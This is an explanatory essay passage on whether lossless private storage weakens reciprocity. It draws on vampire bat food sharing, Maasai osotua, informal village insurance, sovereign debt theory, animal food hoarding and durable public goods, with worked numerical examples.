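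Let *h* be the chance that each partner goes hungry on a given night, and ρ the correlation between their luck, from 0 if it is independent to 1 if they always go hungry together. The chance that A is hungry while B has food to spare is

*x* = *h*(1 − *h*)(1 − ρ),

and the chance of the reverse is the same. Suppose that a partner who refuses to help never gets help again. Helping costs *c* now, and on each later night it brings an expected net gain of *x*(*b* − *c*). If the partnership survives from one night to the next with probability *w*, helping is worthwhile when

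*c*/*b* < *wx*/(1 − *w* + *wx*).

The table gives the highest ratio of cost to benefit at which helping is worthwhile, for partnerships with *w* = 0.99.

| Chance of going hungry each night | Independent luck | Correlation of 0.9 | Always hungry together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 7 in 100 (adult bats) | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 33 in 100 (young bats) | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 99 in 100 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0 |

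An adult bat should help a partner whose luck is independent of its own as long as it loses no more than 87% of what the partner gains. If bats went hungry only once in a thousand nights, that limit would fall to 9%. Very frequent hunger also weakens the case for helping, because partners then rarely have anything to give. Need therefore supports reciprocity best when it is neither rare nor constant, and its effect can disappear when partners have bad luck at the same time. However, the table holds the benefit fixed, and a rare need can still justify a large sacrifice if going without help is disastrous.

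Vampire bats seem to meet the timing condition fairly well, since they usually feed alone. Ripperger and Carter (2021), in *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, put proximity sensors on 50 wild females. Closely bonded bats left the roost separately but often met far from it. The median encounter lasted one second, so one bat may fail to feed on a night when its partner succeeds. The same condition makes some osotua partners better than others. Disease or theft may hit one herd and miss the next, so a neighbour may still be able to help. In a drought, the neighbour has no cattle to spare either, but a partner in a wetter district may have plenty.

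### When need leads to theft

The hungrier an animal is, the more it gains from a gift of food, but also from taking food by force. Severe hunger also weakens the threat of losing future help, which keeps reciprocity going, because a bat that will die tonight without blood has nothing to lose if its partner refuses to help next month.

The bats that share food also compete for it. In 1,050 hours of observing captive bats at their feeders, Ripperger and Carter's team saw 1,300 competitive interactions and 277 cases of two bats feeding from the same spout. Stealing is harder in the roost, because the blood is in the donor's stomach and a hungry bat gets none unless the donor regurgitates it. Cattle, however, can be taken without the owner's cooperation. A desperate herder can ask a partner for ten animals or steal them from a stranger, and theft is one of the losses that lead Maasai herders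 to ask their osotua partners for help.

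## Private storage as a substitute for a partner

A herder who has lost his cattle doesn't have to ask a partner for more, or steal them, if he has savings that have kept their value. Economists call covering bad periods from one's own savings self-insurance. The argument's third premise is that lossless private storage makes self-insurance so easy that a partner's help is worth less and givers sacrifice more.

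The theory behind this premise comes mostly from economists who study poor villages and indebted governments. In both settings, parties insure or lend to one another even though no court can make them pay. Such an arrangement is self-enforcing if everyone prefers to keep paying, even when paying is most costly.

### Staying or leaving

Suppose an agent has an income of *y* this period and the arrangement asks it to give away *g*. Let *u*(*c*) be the value it gets from consuming *c*, and δ its discount factor. Let *S* be what it can expect from the next period onwards if it stays, and *L* what it can expect if it leaves. It will give only if

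*u*(*y* − *g*) + δ*S* ≥ *u*(*y*) + δ*L*.

This is the participation constraint. The left side is the lifetime value of staying, and the right side is the lifetime value of leaving. The constraint is hardest to meet after the agent has had good luck, because the agent then has to give.

A leaver that can't store anything must consume all of *y* at once, even though the last part is worth little. A leaver with a store can put *x* aside and begin the next period with *sx*, where *s* is the retention rate. It chooses *x* to maximize *u*(*y* − *x*) + δ*L*(*sx*), where *L*(*sx*) is the value of being alone with savings of *sx*. Better storage therefore raises the value of leaving.

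Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, worked out how much risk households can share under this constraint when they cannot store anything. In one of their examples, two households each have a one-in-ten chance per period of losing half their income. They eventually share all their risk if their discount factor is above 0.965, and can't share any if it is below 0.855. Between these values, the lucky household covers less than half of the other's loss, and the other repays a little each period. If one household alone suffers a new loss, that cancels the old debt and starts a new one.

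Ligon and colleagues tested the model on records from three villages in southern India. The model explained how households' consumption responded to changes in their income much better than a model of complete sharing did, but wealthier households consumed less than it predicted. The researchers also had to ignore saving in the test. In one village, recorded income was between 1.6 and 2.9 times recorded consumption, so either the survey was wrong or these households were saving a great deal.

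### A partner against a store

A small example shows how much storage matters. Two agents alternate between receiving 3 units and 1 unit, with one receiving 3 whenever the other receives 1. Consuming *c* units is worth ln *c*, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If the agent with 3 units always gives 1 to the other, both consume 2 in every period.

A lucky agent that refuses to give loses its partner for good. From then on it saves *x* whenever it receives 3 and recovers *sx* when it receives 1. The pattern repeats every two periods, so it is enough to compare two periods of sharing with two periods alone. Equal sharing holds if

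(1 + δ) ln 2 ≥ the maximum over *x* of ln(3 − *x*) + δ ln(1 + *sx*).

Without storage, the right side is just ln 3, and the condition becomes δ ≥ ln 3/ln 2 − 1, which is about 0.585. With storage, the leaver does best by saving

*x* = (3δ*s* − 1)/(*s*(1 + δ)),

or nothing if this is negative. For agents with δ = 0.6, equal sharing fails once *s* passes about 0.7, at which point a leaver would save about a quarter of a unit. For more patient agents with δ = 0.9, it fails only at about 0.99. If *s* = 1, it fails for every δ below 1. The leaver could then save 1 unit and consume 2 in every period, exactly as it did with its partner, and an impatient agent can do slightly better by saving a little less.

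However, when equal sharing violates the constraint, a smaller gift may still satisfy it. The table shows the largest gift that satisfies it, up to the 1 unit that makes consumption equal.

| Retention rate *s* | Largest gift if δ = 0.6 | Largest gift if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Sharing shrinks as storage improves, but it continues because a reliable partner is a store that loses nothing. An agent that gives half a unit today gets half a unit back tomorrow, while an agent that stores it gets back only *s*/2. As long as the agent's own store loses anything and δ is above one third, some gift is better than saving. This is the arithmetic behind the remark about storing meat in the belly of one's brother. At *s* = 1 the two stores are equally good, so the agent is indifferent between making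 the gifts in the last row and saving the same amount. If savings earn any interest, the agent's own store is better and no gifts remain.

### When luck is random

When good periods alternate, a leaver can easily plan its saving because each good period comes two periods after the last. Suppose instead that a coin toss in each period decides which agent gets 3 units and which gets 1. Sharing equally still gives both agents 2 units every period, but a leaver can now have several bad periods in a row. If it saves 1 unit after its first good period and then tries to consume 2 in every period, there is a 55% chance that it will run short at least once in the next ten.

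Equal sharing now requires δ to be at least about 0.74 without storage and about 0.80 with lossless storage. When the agents took turns, lossless storage ruled out equal sharing if they were at all impatient. Sharing is still possible here because a partner can help for as long as the bad luck lasts, while a lossless store returns only what its owner put in.

The coin toss overstates the value of a partner, though, because the two agents are never unlucky together. In *The Curse of Poverty and the Blessings of Wealth*, Blume and Ritzberger (2014) study a harsher case based on vampire bats. In each period, each of two agents finds two units of food with probability *p* and otherwise finds nothing. It must then eat one unit or die. Unlike bats, the agents can store leftovers indefinitely without loss.

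If *p* is below one half, very patient agents never share in this model. Both are likely to die before long, so a favour will probably not be returned. If *p* is above one half, they can share as long as both have something in store. With *p* = 3/4, the formulas give an agent these chances of never starving:

| Units each agent has in store at the start | Alone | Sharing only when it pays the giver | Always sharing |
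|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 71% | 89% |
| 1 | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| 2 | 96% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Suppose both agents have one unit in store, and today only one of them finds food. If it gives a unit to its partner, its own chance of never starving is 96.8%, slightly better than the 96.3% it would have if it refused and went on alone with two units in store. Now suppose both stores are empty. Giving away the spare unit leaves the agent with nothing in store and a 71% chance, while refusing leaves it with one unit and an 89% chance, so it refuses and its partner dies. Even if the partner could promise to share perfectly from then on, the giver's chance would only rise to 89%, no better than going alone.

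The agents thus stop sharing when one of them needs help most, and they share more readily when they have savings. This partly contradicts what the third premise suggests. Savings make leaving safer, but they also let an agent give without risking its own life. In a second version of the model, the agents can give from their stores as well as from the day's food, so neither has to starve as long as the other has food left.

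Without storage, the same agents would always share, because the second unit of food would rot overnight, and both would survive any period in which at least one of them found food. But with *p* = 3/4, neither would find food in one period out of 16 on average, and then both would die. With lossless storage, they share less but are better off. They refuse each other help in some emergencies, yet each has at least a 71% chance of never starving.

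### How better storage can do harm

The same conflict appears in economists' models of village insurance. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2000), in *Mutual Insurance, Individual Savings and Limited Commitment*, add private storage to a model of self-enforcing insurance and find that improving the storage can make households better or worse off.

Better storage can harm the agents who take turns. With δ = 0.6, raising the retention rate from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces the largest gift they can sustain from 1 to 0.81. The lucky agent then consumes 2.19 and the unlucky one 1.81, so their consumption is less even than before. Neither agent stores anything, but the lucky one gives less because it could now use the better storage if it stopped cooperating.

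Storage helps most when everyone has bad luck at once. Suppose both agents receive 3 in the same period and 1 in the next. Neither can insure the other, so without storage they consume 3 and 1. With *s* = 0.9 and δ = 0.9, each can consume about 2.16 in the good period and 1.75 in the bad one. Bold and Dercon (2009), in *Contract Design in Insurance Groups*, describe the 2000 paper as showing that saving lets a group cope with losses that hit all its members, but that the ability to self-insure makes leaving more attractive and crowds out mutual insurance.

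Who holds the savings also matters. In their later paper, Ligon and colleagues explain that a household likely to want to leave can let others hold some of its wealth as a kind of bond. The others can then trust it more, because it will lose the bond if it leaves. If the household stores that wealth itself, leaving becomes more tempting. An escrow account works similarly. Karaivanov shows that it reduces what a lucky agent can gain by breaking its word.

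Ábrahám and Laczó (2017), in *Efficient Risk Sharing with Limited Commitment and Storage*, separate these effects by letting agents store both privately and in common. Private storage lowers welfare because it makes leaving more attractive, while a common store that leavers can't touch raises welfare in the long run. If stored goods keep their value well or earn a return, the benefit of the common store can exceed the harm from private storage, but otherwise the harm can be larger.

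These models assume that each side can see how lucky the other has been. Ábrahám and Laczó report a result by the economists Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota that if agents can hide both their income and their savings, sharing risk protects them no better than saving alone, even when they can bind themselves to keep their promises. This is because an agent can claim to have had bad luck, collect help and secretly save it. A bank balance is much easier to hide than a Maasai herd, so money may weaken sharing both because it keeps its value and because people can hide it.

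### Borrowers who can save

The most extreme result on storage comes from the study of government debt. Creditors can't repossess a country, and courts can't easily make it pay. A common explanation is that countries repay to protect their reputation, since a country that defaults may be unable to borrow the next time it needs money. Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, prove that the threat of losing future loans cannot support any lending if a country that defaults can still save on market terms.

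Suppose lenders never let a country owe more than 100, and charge 10% interest. The country uses the loans to even out its good and bad years. It owes 100 when a good year begins, and repays 40 plus 10 in interest. In the bad year that follows, it borrows the 40 again and pays 6 in interest. The table compares this with a country that defaults at the start of the good year and saves instead.

| | If it keeps its word | If it defaults and saves |
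|---|---|---|
| Good year | Pays 50, and its debt falls to 60 | Saves 40 and keeps 10 to spend |
| Bad year | Receives 34 after interest, and its debt returns to 100 | Withdraws its savings, now worth 44 |

The defaulter has 10 more to spend each year. Its savings always equal the gap between 100 and the debt it would have owed, so it can use savings for everything it used to do with loans. It also no longer pays interest on the 100. Losing access to credit is no punishment, because it never needs credit again.

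The general proof applies the same idea to random incomes. Let *W* be the market value of all the country's future income. The country can't owe more than that, so let *k* be the smallest fraction for which its debt never exceeds *kW*. Once its debt is close enough to this ceiling, the country defaults and buys assets with the money it would have used for its next repayment. It chooses assets that will always be worth *kW* minus the debt it would have owed. This difference is never negative, so the country can pay for everything in advance and nobody has to trust it. From the next year on, it has *k* times its income more to spend each year than if it had kept repaying. If *k* is above zero, the country will therefore default at some point. Lenders can foresee this, so *k* must be zero and they lend nothing based on reputation alone.

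The result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the defaulter can buy assets that pay out in exactly the years when it is unlucky. Such assets make the result much stronger than in the coin-toss example, where a leaver had only a plain store that could run out. Bulow and Rogoff argue that world markets come close to offering them, since a country can, for example, hedge against changes in its export prices. Ligon and colleagues agree that accounts of this kind would undo informal insurance in a village with no other penalty for leaving, but they don't think most villagers have access to them. *Market Power and Asset Contractibility in Dynamic Insurance Contracts* (2016) likewise finds that insurance contracts which either side can leave still smooth consumption much better than private saving.

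The other assumption is that savings earn enough interest. At an interest rate of zero, the defaulter in the table would gain nothing by defaulting on its debt of 100. Bulow and Rogoff exclude this case by assuming that *W* is finite, which requires the interest rate to be high enough relative to growth. The economists Christian Hellwig and Guido Lorenzoni later proved that countries can sustain debt through the threat of losing credit if interest rates are low enough. Similarly, in the last row of the earlier table, gifts of 0.50 and 0.89 can just be sustained when a store neither loses nor earns anything.

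### Can a defaulter trust its bank?

Governments do borrow and often repay, so economists have looked for what Bulow and Rogoff left out. One reply is that a country which defaults may lose trust in other relationships too, so that its trade, output or investment suffers. Aguiar and Amador (2013), in *Sovereign Debt*, cite work by Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe as an example of this view. Suppose some governments value honesty for its own sake and others don't, and nobody can tell them apart in advance. A default then gives trading partners and investors information about which kind of government they are dealing with. The defaulter in the table gains 10 a year from its savings, but it may lose a trade agreement worth 15.

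Bulow and Rogoff had allowed for something like this. In their example, a default sets off a trade war, and the country can borrow only as much as the trade war would cost it. On this view, the lending relationship relies on another relationship that savings can't replace. The objection is fair, but it does little for the third premise. Agents that deal with each other in many ways may keep their word on insurance to protect their other dealings.

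Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, question whether the defaulter's savings are safe. A country that saves with a foreign bank relies on the bank to pay it back. Bulow and Rogoff assumed that courts would force the bank to repay, although no court can force the country to repay its own loans. Kletzer and Wright remove this advantage by assuming that nobody can force anyone to pay.

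Kletzer and Wright then show how lenders could get a defaulter to pay. After a default, no lender deals with the country until it has made a payment to its original lender. Suppose a second lender breaks this rule and helps the country in a bad year. When the country is due to repay the second lender, the original lender offers to take it back for a smaller payment. The country accepts and never repays the second lender. Other lenders expect this, so they don't help defaulters. Kletzer and Wright call this "cheating the cheater" and cite a parallel among the Maghribi traders of the Middle Ages.

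In their model, goods can't be stored from one period to the next, so saving requires trusting someone else. A defaulter with gold in its own vault doesn't rely on anyone's promise, so other lenders can't punish it by cheating. But the gold pays out no more in a bad year than its owner put in, so the defaulter loses the insurance that made Bulow and Rogoff's result so strong. Whether storage can replace a partner therefore depends on who controls it as well as on how well the stored goods last. Money in a bank and prepaid credits hold their value only if the bank or provider keeps its promises.

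Aguiar and Amador describe two further replies. If there are only a few banks, they may prefer not to take a defaulter's deposits, because that would disrupt established lending relationships. A government may also be unable to resist spending its own savings. If rival parties take turns in power, each may spend the reserve before the others can, so the plan of defaulting and then saving fails. The same could happen to a household whose members can't agree to leave the savings alone.

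The historical evidence doesn't settle which reply is right. Bulow and Rogoff cite studies in which poorer countries' ability to borrow depended on the size of their economies and the volume of their trade, while past defaults seem to have had little effect. This suggests that a reputation for repayment did not sustain lending. Kletzer and Wright point out that lending to governments has been very profitable on average, and that lenders and defaulters have usually renegotiated instead of ending their relationship. Aguiar and Amador say the evidence that trade sanctions enforce repayment is mixed.

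### Why patience works both ways

Patience makes reciprocity easier to sustain, but it also makes an agent better at living without help. A patient agent is more willing to cut its consumption in good times to build up a reserve, and bad luck exhausts a larger reserve less often.

David Levine and William Zame showed in 2002 how far this second effect can go. In their model, people cannot insure against bad luck directly, but they can borrow and save in one safe asset. They do almost as well as with complete insurance if they are patient enough, their bad luck is temporary, and no risk hits everyone at once. Losses that last for years or affect the whole economy are much harder to cover this way.

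The agents who take turns show both effects. With δ = 0.9 and no storage, a leaver values its alternating good and bad periods as much as a steady 1.78 units per period, so it gives up about 11% of its consumption by leaving a partner who guarantees 2. With a store that keeps 95%, being alone is worth a steady 1.98 units, and the loss falls to about 1%. Equal sharing still barely satisfies the participation constraint. Leaving would be better if keeping up the partnership took more than 1% of the agent's consumption in time and effort, or if the partner were slightly unreliable.

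Which effect is stronger depends on whether the partner provides something the store can't. When a coin toss decides who is lucky, even a lossless store sometimes runs out. With δ = 0.9, living alone is then worth about as much as a steady 1.95 per period. This is slightly less than the partnership provides, and a patient agent stays with its partner because it gives weight to that small loss over many future periods. In Bulow and Rogoff's model, the saver can buy everything the lender offered, so more patience doesn't help the lender.

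Patience may also strengthen the relationship itself. In Aguiar and Amador's basic model, a country that could default tends to save, because low debts make its promises more believable. If it is patient enough, it eventually saves enough to be fully insured, and it never defaults. Savings and cooperation support each other in this model only because a country that defaulted would lose all access to international markets.

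### What a store can't replace

In all these models, cooperation serves only as insurance. It evens out good and bad periods but doesn't change how much the agents produce. Private storage can do the same, but it can't replace a partner who helps lift a heavy load, teaches a skill or supplies something the agent never had.

Suppose two agents produce 2 units each per period if they work alone and 3 each if they work together. In any period, one of them can cheat by letting the other do the hard part and taking 4 units, but both will then work alone forever. If every unit is worth the same to them and their discount factor is δ, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so they cooperate when δ is at least one half. The retention rate doesn't appear in this condition. Lossless storage lets the cheater keep the 4 units indefinitely, but doesn't replace the unit the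 cheater loses each period by working alone.

Trade between specialists is similar. A potter with a full store of pots still needs a farmer, and saved money is useful only if someone is willing to sell. Bulow and Rogoff's proof depends on the borrower gaining nothing from dealing with one particular lender. They concede that if switching lenders is costly, a country can borrow up to the cost of switching, but they doubt this amount is large compared with the debts of most poorer countries. An agent may lose much more by switching if its partner knows its work well or makes a part that nobody else can make.

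## Hoards, shared stores and lasting public goods

Durable goods can make it easier or harder to leave a group, depending on who controls the store. Grain lasts equally well in a household's own loft and in a village granary, but a household that breaks with its neighbours keeps only the grain in its loft and loses its claim on the granary.

| Kind of store | Who can use it | What an agent loses by leaving the group |
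|---|---|---|
| Private hoard | Only its owner | Nothing |
| Pilfered hoard | The owner, who filled it for its own use, and any thief who finds it | The chance to steal from the others |
| Communal store | The members of the group that fills it | Its share of the contents |
| Lasting public good, such as a bridge | Everyone, including those who did not help to make it | Nothing, if it can still reach the good |

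### When hoarding pays the hoarder

Many birds and mammals hide food in autumn and live on it in winter. According to Stanford University's *Hoarding Food*, a Clark's nutcracker may hide more than 30,000 pine seeds in a season, four or five to a cache. Hiding food takes energy and exposes the animal to predators, so it is worthwhile only if the animal recovers enough of the food. The biologists Malte Andersson and John Krebs argued in 1978 that hoarding can evolve only if a hoarder is more likely than other animals to recover what it hid.

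To see why, suppose a bird hides food that will be worth *V* in winter, at a cost of *k*. It later recovers a fraction *p* of this food, and each of its flockmates finds a fraction *q*. The bird does better than a flockmate that hides nothing if

(*p* − *q*)*V* > *k*.

If five birds are equally likely to find each seed, *p* and *q* are both one fifth, so the condition fails no matter how well the seeds keep. With *V* = 10 and *k* = 1, the hoarder gains 1 and each of the others gains 2.

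By contrast, Smulders (1998), in *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding*, found that hoarding can spread in a group-living species even if hoarders have no special means of finding their own caches. The example shows how this could happen. The hoarder does worse than its flockmates but still gains 1, while birds in a flock where nobody hides food gain nothing. Hoarding can therefore spread if birds compete mainly with other flocks. A small flock helps, because each bird then finds a larger share of what it hid.

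Hoarders benefit when they recover their own food. Wauters, Suhonen and Dhondt (1995), in *Fitness consequences of hoarding behaviour in the Eurasian red squirrel*, found that squirrels which recovered many of their hidden seeds gained weight and were more likely to survive the spring breeding season.

### Robbing and being robbed

Some animals can steal more easily than others. *The Effect of Dominance on Food Hoarding* (Brodin, Lundborg and Clark, 2001) models two birds that feed in different parts of the trees. Only the dominant bird can raid the other's part. Both birds decide in autumn how much food to hide, and the dominant also decides how much of the winter to spend raiding.

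If both birds are equally good at finding the subordinate's caches, the dominant should hide nothing. If the subordinate is four times as good as the dominant at finding them, the dominant should hide about 23,000 items and the subordinate about 32,000. Brodin and colleagues know of no species in which high-ranking animals refrain from storing, which they take as a sign that real hoarders have an advantage in finding their own food. This advantage could come from memory, a separate hoarding area or individual preferences for certain kinds of hiding place.

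If the birds expect a hard winter, the dominant should store almost as much as the subordinate. If the hard winter is unexpected, the dominant will have stored too little and should spend more time stealing.

Theft can be very common even where no animal has a higher rank. *Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior* (Vander Wall and Jenkins, 2003) reports that hoarders often lose between 2% and 30% of their caches a day. At the lower rate, half the food is gone in about five weeks, and at the higher rate in two days. *Incomplete recovery of seeds from scatterhoards by granivorous rodents* reports an even faster loss, with kangaroo rats raiding 108 of 210 researcher-made caches in one night.

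Because of theft, a seed that never rots may have a retention rate of only 0.7 a day for its owner. But theft, unlike rot, leaves the seed for another animal to eat. Vander Wall and Jenkins argue that many hoarders can tolerate heavy losses because they also steal from the neighbours that rob them.

Suppose eleven rodents with overlapping ranges hide 100 seeds each. Each recovers 40 of its own, and each of its ten neighbours takes 6. Every animal then ends up with 100 seeds, 60 of them stolen. If one animal stops hiding seeds and only steals, it gets 60, while the others get 94 each. It does worse than the hoarders unless the effort and risk of hiding 100 seeds at least cancel out the benefit of 34 seeds.

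Vander Wall and Jenkins say that this resembles cooperation but comes from each animal's pursuit of its own interest. Hoarders benefit their neighbours, but not willingly. In an experiment in *Chickadees are selfish group members when it comes to food caching* (2010), for example, the birds hid food on surfaces facing away from a familiar flockmate when one was watching. When none was watching, they used all the available sites equally.

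These hoarders fit the hypothesis fairly well, since their food lasts and they don't offer it to one another. But most of the rodents among them live alone, which could explain both why they store food for themselves and why they have no partners to give it to.

### Stores that a group keeps

Acorn woodpeckers also live on stored food, but each family group shares its store, so a bird that adds an acorn may be feeding its relatives as well as itself. Some adults stay with their parents and help to raise young that are not their own. According to *Lifetime reproductive benefits of cooperative polygamy vary for males and females*, which draws on a Californian population studied since 1968, helping is a fallback for birds that are not breeding. In most years it adds little to the number of young the group raises, so the shared store may be better evidence of cooperation than the helping.

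Brandt's voles, which live in groups on the Mongolian steppe and don't hibernate, keep shared food stores underground. Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *The Individual Division of Food Hoarding in Autumn Brandt's Voles*, marked 90 voles in nine burrows, supplied some of the burrows with peanuts and filmed the animals for four days. Some voles carried food home dozens of times and others only a few times, but every vole could eat from its burrow's store.

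This may mean that some voles live off the work of others. Zhang and colleagues expected voles that hoarded little to do more of another job, such as keeping watch, but found no sign of it. Their cameras covered only a small area above ground, so they could have missed other work. The frequent hoarders were no heavier than the rest, but they performed better in a maze that tested spatial memory. Neither sex hoarded more than the other.

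Both species store food that lasts for months and still provide for others, which is evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, that cooperation requires goods that spoil. Kinship may explain much of this. Vander Wall and Jenkins name acorn woodpeckers and beavers as the exceptions in which kinship could account for high levels of pilfering. But if kinship can support cooperation when food doesn't spoil, then spoilage isn't necessary for cooperation. The animals still get hungry every day, so these cases don't show whether cooperation requires recurring need.

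A simulation suggests that need matters even when a group can store food. *Food for all* (Angourakis, Santos and colleagues, 2015) models agents that decide whether to store food in a cooperative stock and adjust their choices by trial and error. In the simulation, cooperative stocks emerge and last only if the agents depend heavily on stored food and face some outside pressure, and these stocks do best in harsh environments. Moderately strict norms that control reciprocity help, but too much control makes cooperative storage less likely.

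### What a leaver gives up

Even a common store that pays very little can relax the participation constraint, because a leaver loses access to it.

In the earlier example, two agents took turns receiving 3 units and 1 unit. With a discount factor of 0.9 and lossless private storage, the largest gift they could sustain was 0.89 units, slightly less than the 1 unit needed for equal shares. Equal sharing becomes worthwhile if they also own a common store that gives each of them 0.003 units a period, and if an agent who leaves the arrangement loses this income at once.

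The common store has to pay something for this to work. If the agents' total income never changes, they have no bad year in which to use up the store, so losing one that earns nothing hardly matters. Ábrahám and Laczó calculate how high the return must be in an example where two agents have random incomes that always add up to the same total. Both can save privately if they leave, and the common store is as large as is best for the pair. With a discount factor of 0.8, the results are these:

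| Retention rate of both kinds of storage | Effect of introducing storage |
|---|---|
| Below 0.91 | None, because even an agent on its own would not store anything |
| 0.91 to about 1.03 | Only a leaver would store, so the agents share less and are worse off |
| About 1.03 to 1.057 | The agents use a common store but are still worse off than without storage |
| 1.057 to 1.21 | They are better off in the long run, but not by enough to repay the cost of building the store |
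| 1.21 to 1.25 | They are better off even after paying that cost |

Rates above 1 mean that the stored goods earn a return. A rate of 1, where storage brings neither loss nor return, falls in the second row. In that row, storage has exactly the effect described in the argument's third premise. The agents could counteract this effect by building a common store, but they would give up more for it than they would gain from it.

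More patient agents have less to gain from storage. With a discount factor of 0.9, the pair could share all their risk without it. Storage can still make them better off in the long run if its return is above 5.4%, but never by enough to make up for what they give up to build the common store.

When the common store is the right size, neither agent wants to save privately as well. The common store already serves the same purpose as their own savings and, unlike private savings, makes future sharing easier. This result assumes that both kinds of storage earn the same return and that someone manages the common store well.

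Ábrahám and Laczó cite a real example, the Seed Store in Palanpur, an Indian village that the economists Christopher Bliss and Nicholas Stern studied. Villagers own shares in this cooperative, borrow seed for planting and repay it after the harvest. They can postpone repayment in hard times, so the store also provides some insurance. Those who remain unable to repay lose their membership and their access to seed.

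Records from three other Indian villages offer some indirect support for the model. Ábrahám and Laczó found that, among households with the same current income and past consumption, those with higher past incomes consumed slightly less. Their model predicts this pattern with a common store but not without storage. They acknowledge, however, that other explanations of incomplete sharing could predict it too.

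### Public goods that last

*The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics and Nature of Social Dilemmas* (Brown and Taddei, 2007) shows that durability can either encourage or discourage cooperation. It could discourage cooperation because people can benefit from a durable good without contributing to it. Someone who never helped to pay for a bridge, for example, can still cross it long after the builders have stopped contributing.

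In their model, a fraction *p* of a large population cooperates by producing a public good, and the rest, called defectors, produce nothing. Let *e* be the stock of the good, *c* the rate at which cooperators produce it and *u* the rate at which it decays. The stock then changes at the rate

*cp* − *ue*.

Here *c* is a rate of production, not the cost of helping. A lower *u* means a higher retention rate. If everyone cooperates, the stock settles at *c*/*u*.

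Payoffs depend on the current stock, including whatever past cooperators left behind. A cooperator gets *e* + (1 − *e*)*S* and a defector gets *eT*. When the stock is 1, a cooperator gets 1 and a defector gets *T*. When there is no stock, a cooperator gets *S* and a defector gets nothing. Whichever type earns more becomes more common, so cooperators spread when

*S* + (1 − *T* − *S*)*e* > 0.

If production and decay are equally fast, the values of *T* and *S* give three familiar games:

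- In a prisoner's dilemma (*T* above 1, *S* below 0), defecting pays more whatever the others do.
- In a stag hunt (*T* below 1, *S* below 0), it pays to do what the others do.
- In a snowdrift game (*T* above 1, *S* above 0), it pays to do the opposite of what the others do.

For example, *T* = 1.1 and *S* = −0.5 make a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators do better than defectors only when −0.5 + 0.4*e* is positive, which requires a stock above 1.25. If *u* equals *c*, a population of cooperators maintains a stock of only 1. A defector then gets 1.1 while a cooperator gets 1, and cooperation dies out. If *u* falls below 0.8*c*, a population of cooperators can keep the stock above 1.25. With *u* = 0.5*c*, the stock settles at 2, and a cooperator gets 2.5 while a defector gets 2.2. The game is now a stag hunt, so cooperation can last, but a population of defectors with no stock will still not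 start to cooperate.

With *T* = 1.5 and *S* = 0.5, the game is a snowdrift game, and cooperators do better than defectors only when the stock is below 0.5. If the good decays more than twice as fast as cooperators produce it, the stock never stays above that level, and defectors disappear because they have too little to exploit. Defectors return if the good decays more slowly than this.

| Decay rate | Stock if everyone cooperates | Can full cooperation last if *T* = 1.1 and *S* = −0.5? | Long-run share of cooperators if *T* = 1.5 and *S* = 0.5 |
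|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = 4*c* | 0.25 | No | 100% |
| *u* = *c* | 1 | No | 50% |
| *u* = 0.5*c* | 2 | Yes | 25% |
| *u* = 0.25*c* | 4 | Yes | 12.5% |

Durability has opposite effects in the two cases because a larger stock benefits cooperators more in the first and defectors more in the second. Durability also doesn't promote cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. With *T* = 1.6 and *S* = −0.5, a larger stock only increases the defectors' lead.

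The recovery of cooperation in the first case also depends on Brown and Taddei's assumption that payoffs rise linearly with the stock, however large it becomes. If people had little use for more of the good once the stock reached 1, as with a second bridge beside the first, cooperators might never overtake defectors.

Less cooperation doesn't necessarily make anyone worse off. In the last three rows of the snowdrift column, the stock settles at 0.5 and everyone gets 0.75, even though fewer and fewer people contribute. In the first row everyone contributes, but the good decays so fast that they get only 0.625 each.

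The stock left by earlier generations can matter more than what people do now. With *T* = 1.1 and *S* = −0.5, defectors who inherit a stock of 2 get 2.2 each, while cooperators who start with no stock get −0.5 until they have built one up. In one of Brown and Taddei's simulated stag hunts, 90% of the population cooperated at first, but defectors took over because the stock started at zero and grew slowly.

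### Private reserves in a public goods game

Agents that share a public good may also have private reserves, which can make it harder to see why they cooperate. Van der Gun, in *Resource distribution heterogeneity contributes to positive cooperator assortment*, simulated 160 cooperators and 40 defectors foraging at 20 sites to test whether clumping the sites would bring cooperators together more often. Cooperators made a sacrifice to extract energy, which everyone at the site shared.

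Agents considered leaving a site only when their energy was falling and had dropped below 50, and there was no limit on how much energy they could store. With the initial mix of agents, an average cooperator lost 0.1 units of energy per step. A cooperator that had built up 150 units could lose energy at that rate for 1,000 steps before it considered leaving. Large reserves therefore let cooperators stay at a site while defectors moved in.

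Clumped sites brought cooperators together moderately more often, but van der Gun concludes that hoarding partly hid the effect. Further tests did not settle how much difference hoarding made. Some reserves may be necessary for cooperators to separate from defectors, because without them defectors would leave a site soon after the cooperators and arrive at the same new sites. Van der Gun therefore proposes keeping reserves but fixing the total energy in the model, so that agents can't accumulate it without limit.

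## Sharing among people who can and cannot store

People with large reserves usually differ in other ways from people without them. A village with full granaries tends to be bigger and more permanent than a hunting camp, and its families own land. If the villagers share less than the hunters, the granaries may not be the reason. A clean test would change only how well people can store things. Nobody can do that to a whole society, but economists have come close by offering savings accounts to randomly chosen people.

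### Comparing whole societies

In 1982, the anthropologist James Woodburn divided foraging societies into two kinds. In immediate-return societies, people eat what they find within a few days and store almost nothing. In delayed-return societies, they hold assets that pay off later, such as stored food, boats or fishing weirs. Woodburn saw strong obligations to share and very little inequality in immediate-return societies, including the Hadza of northern Tanzania, with whom he worked from the late 1950s. This fits the hypothesis, but storage is only one of the differences between the two kinds of society. For example, a fishing weir stores no food, but it gives its owners something to defend and a reason to stay near it.

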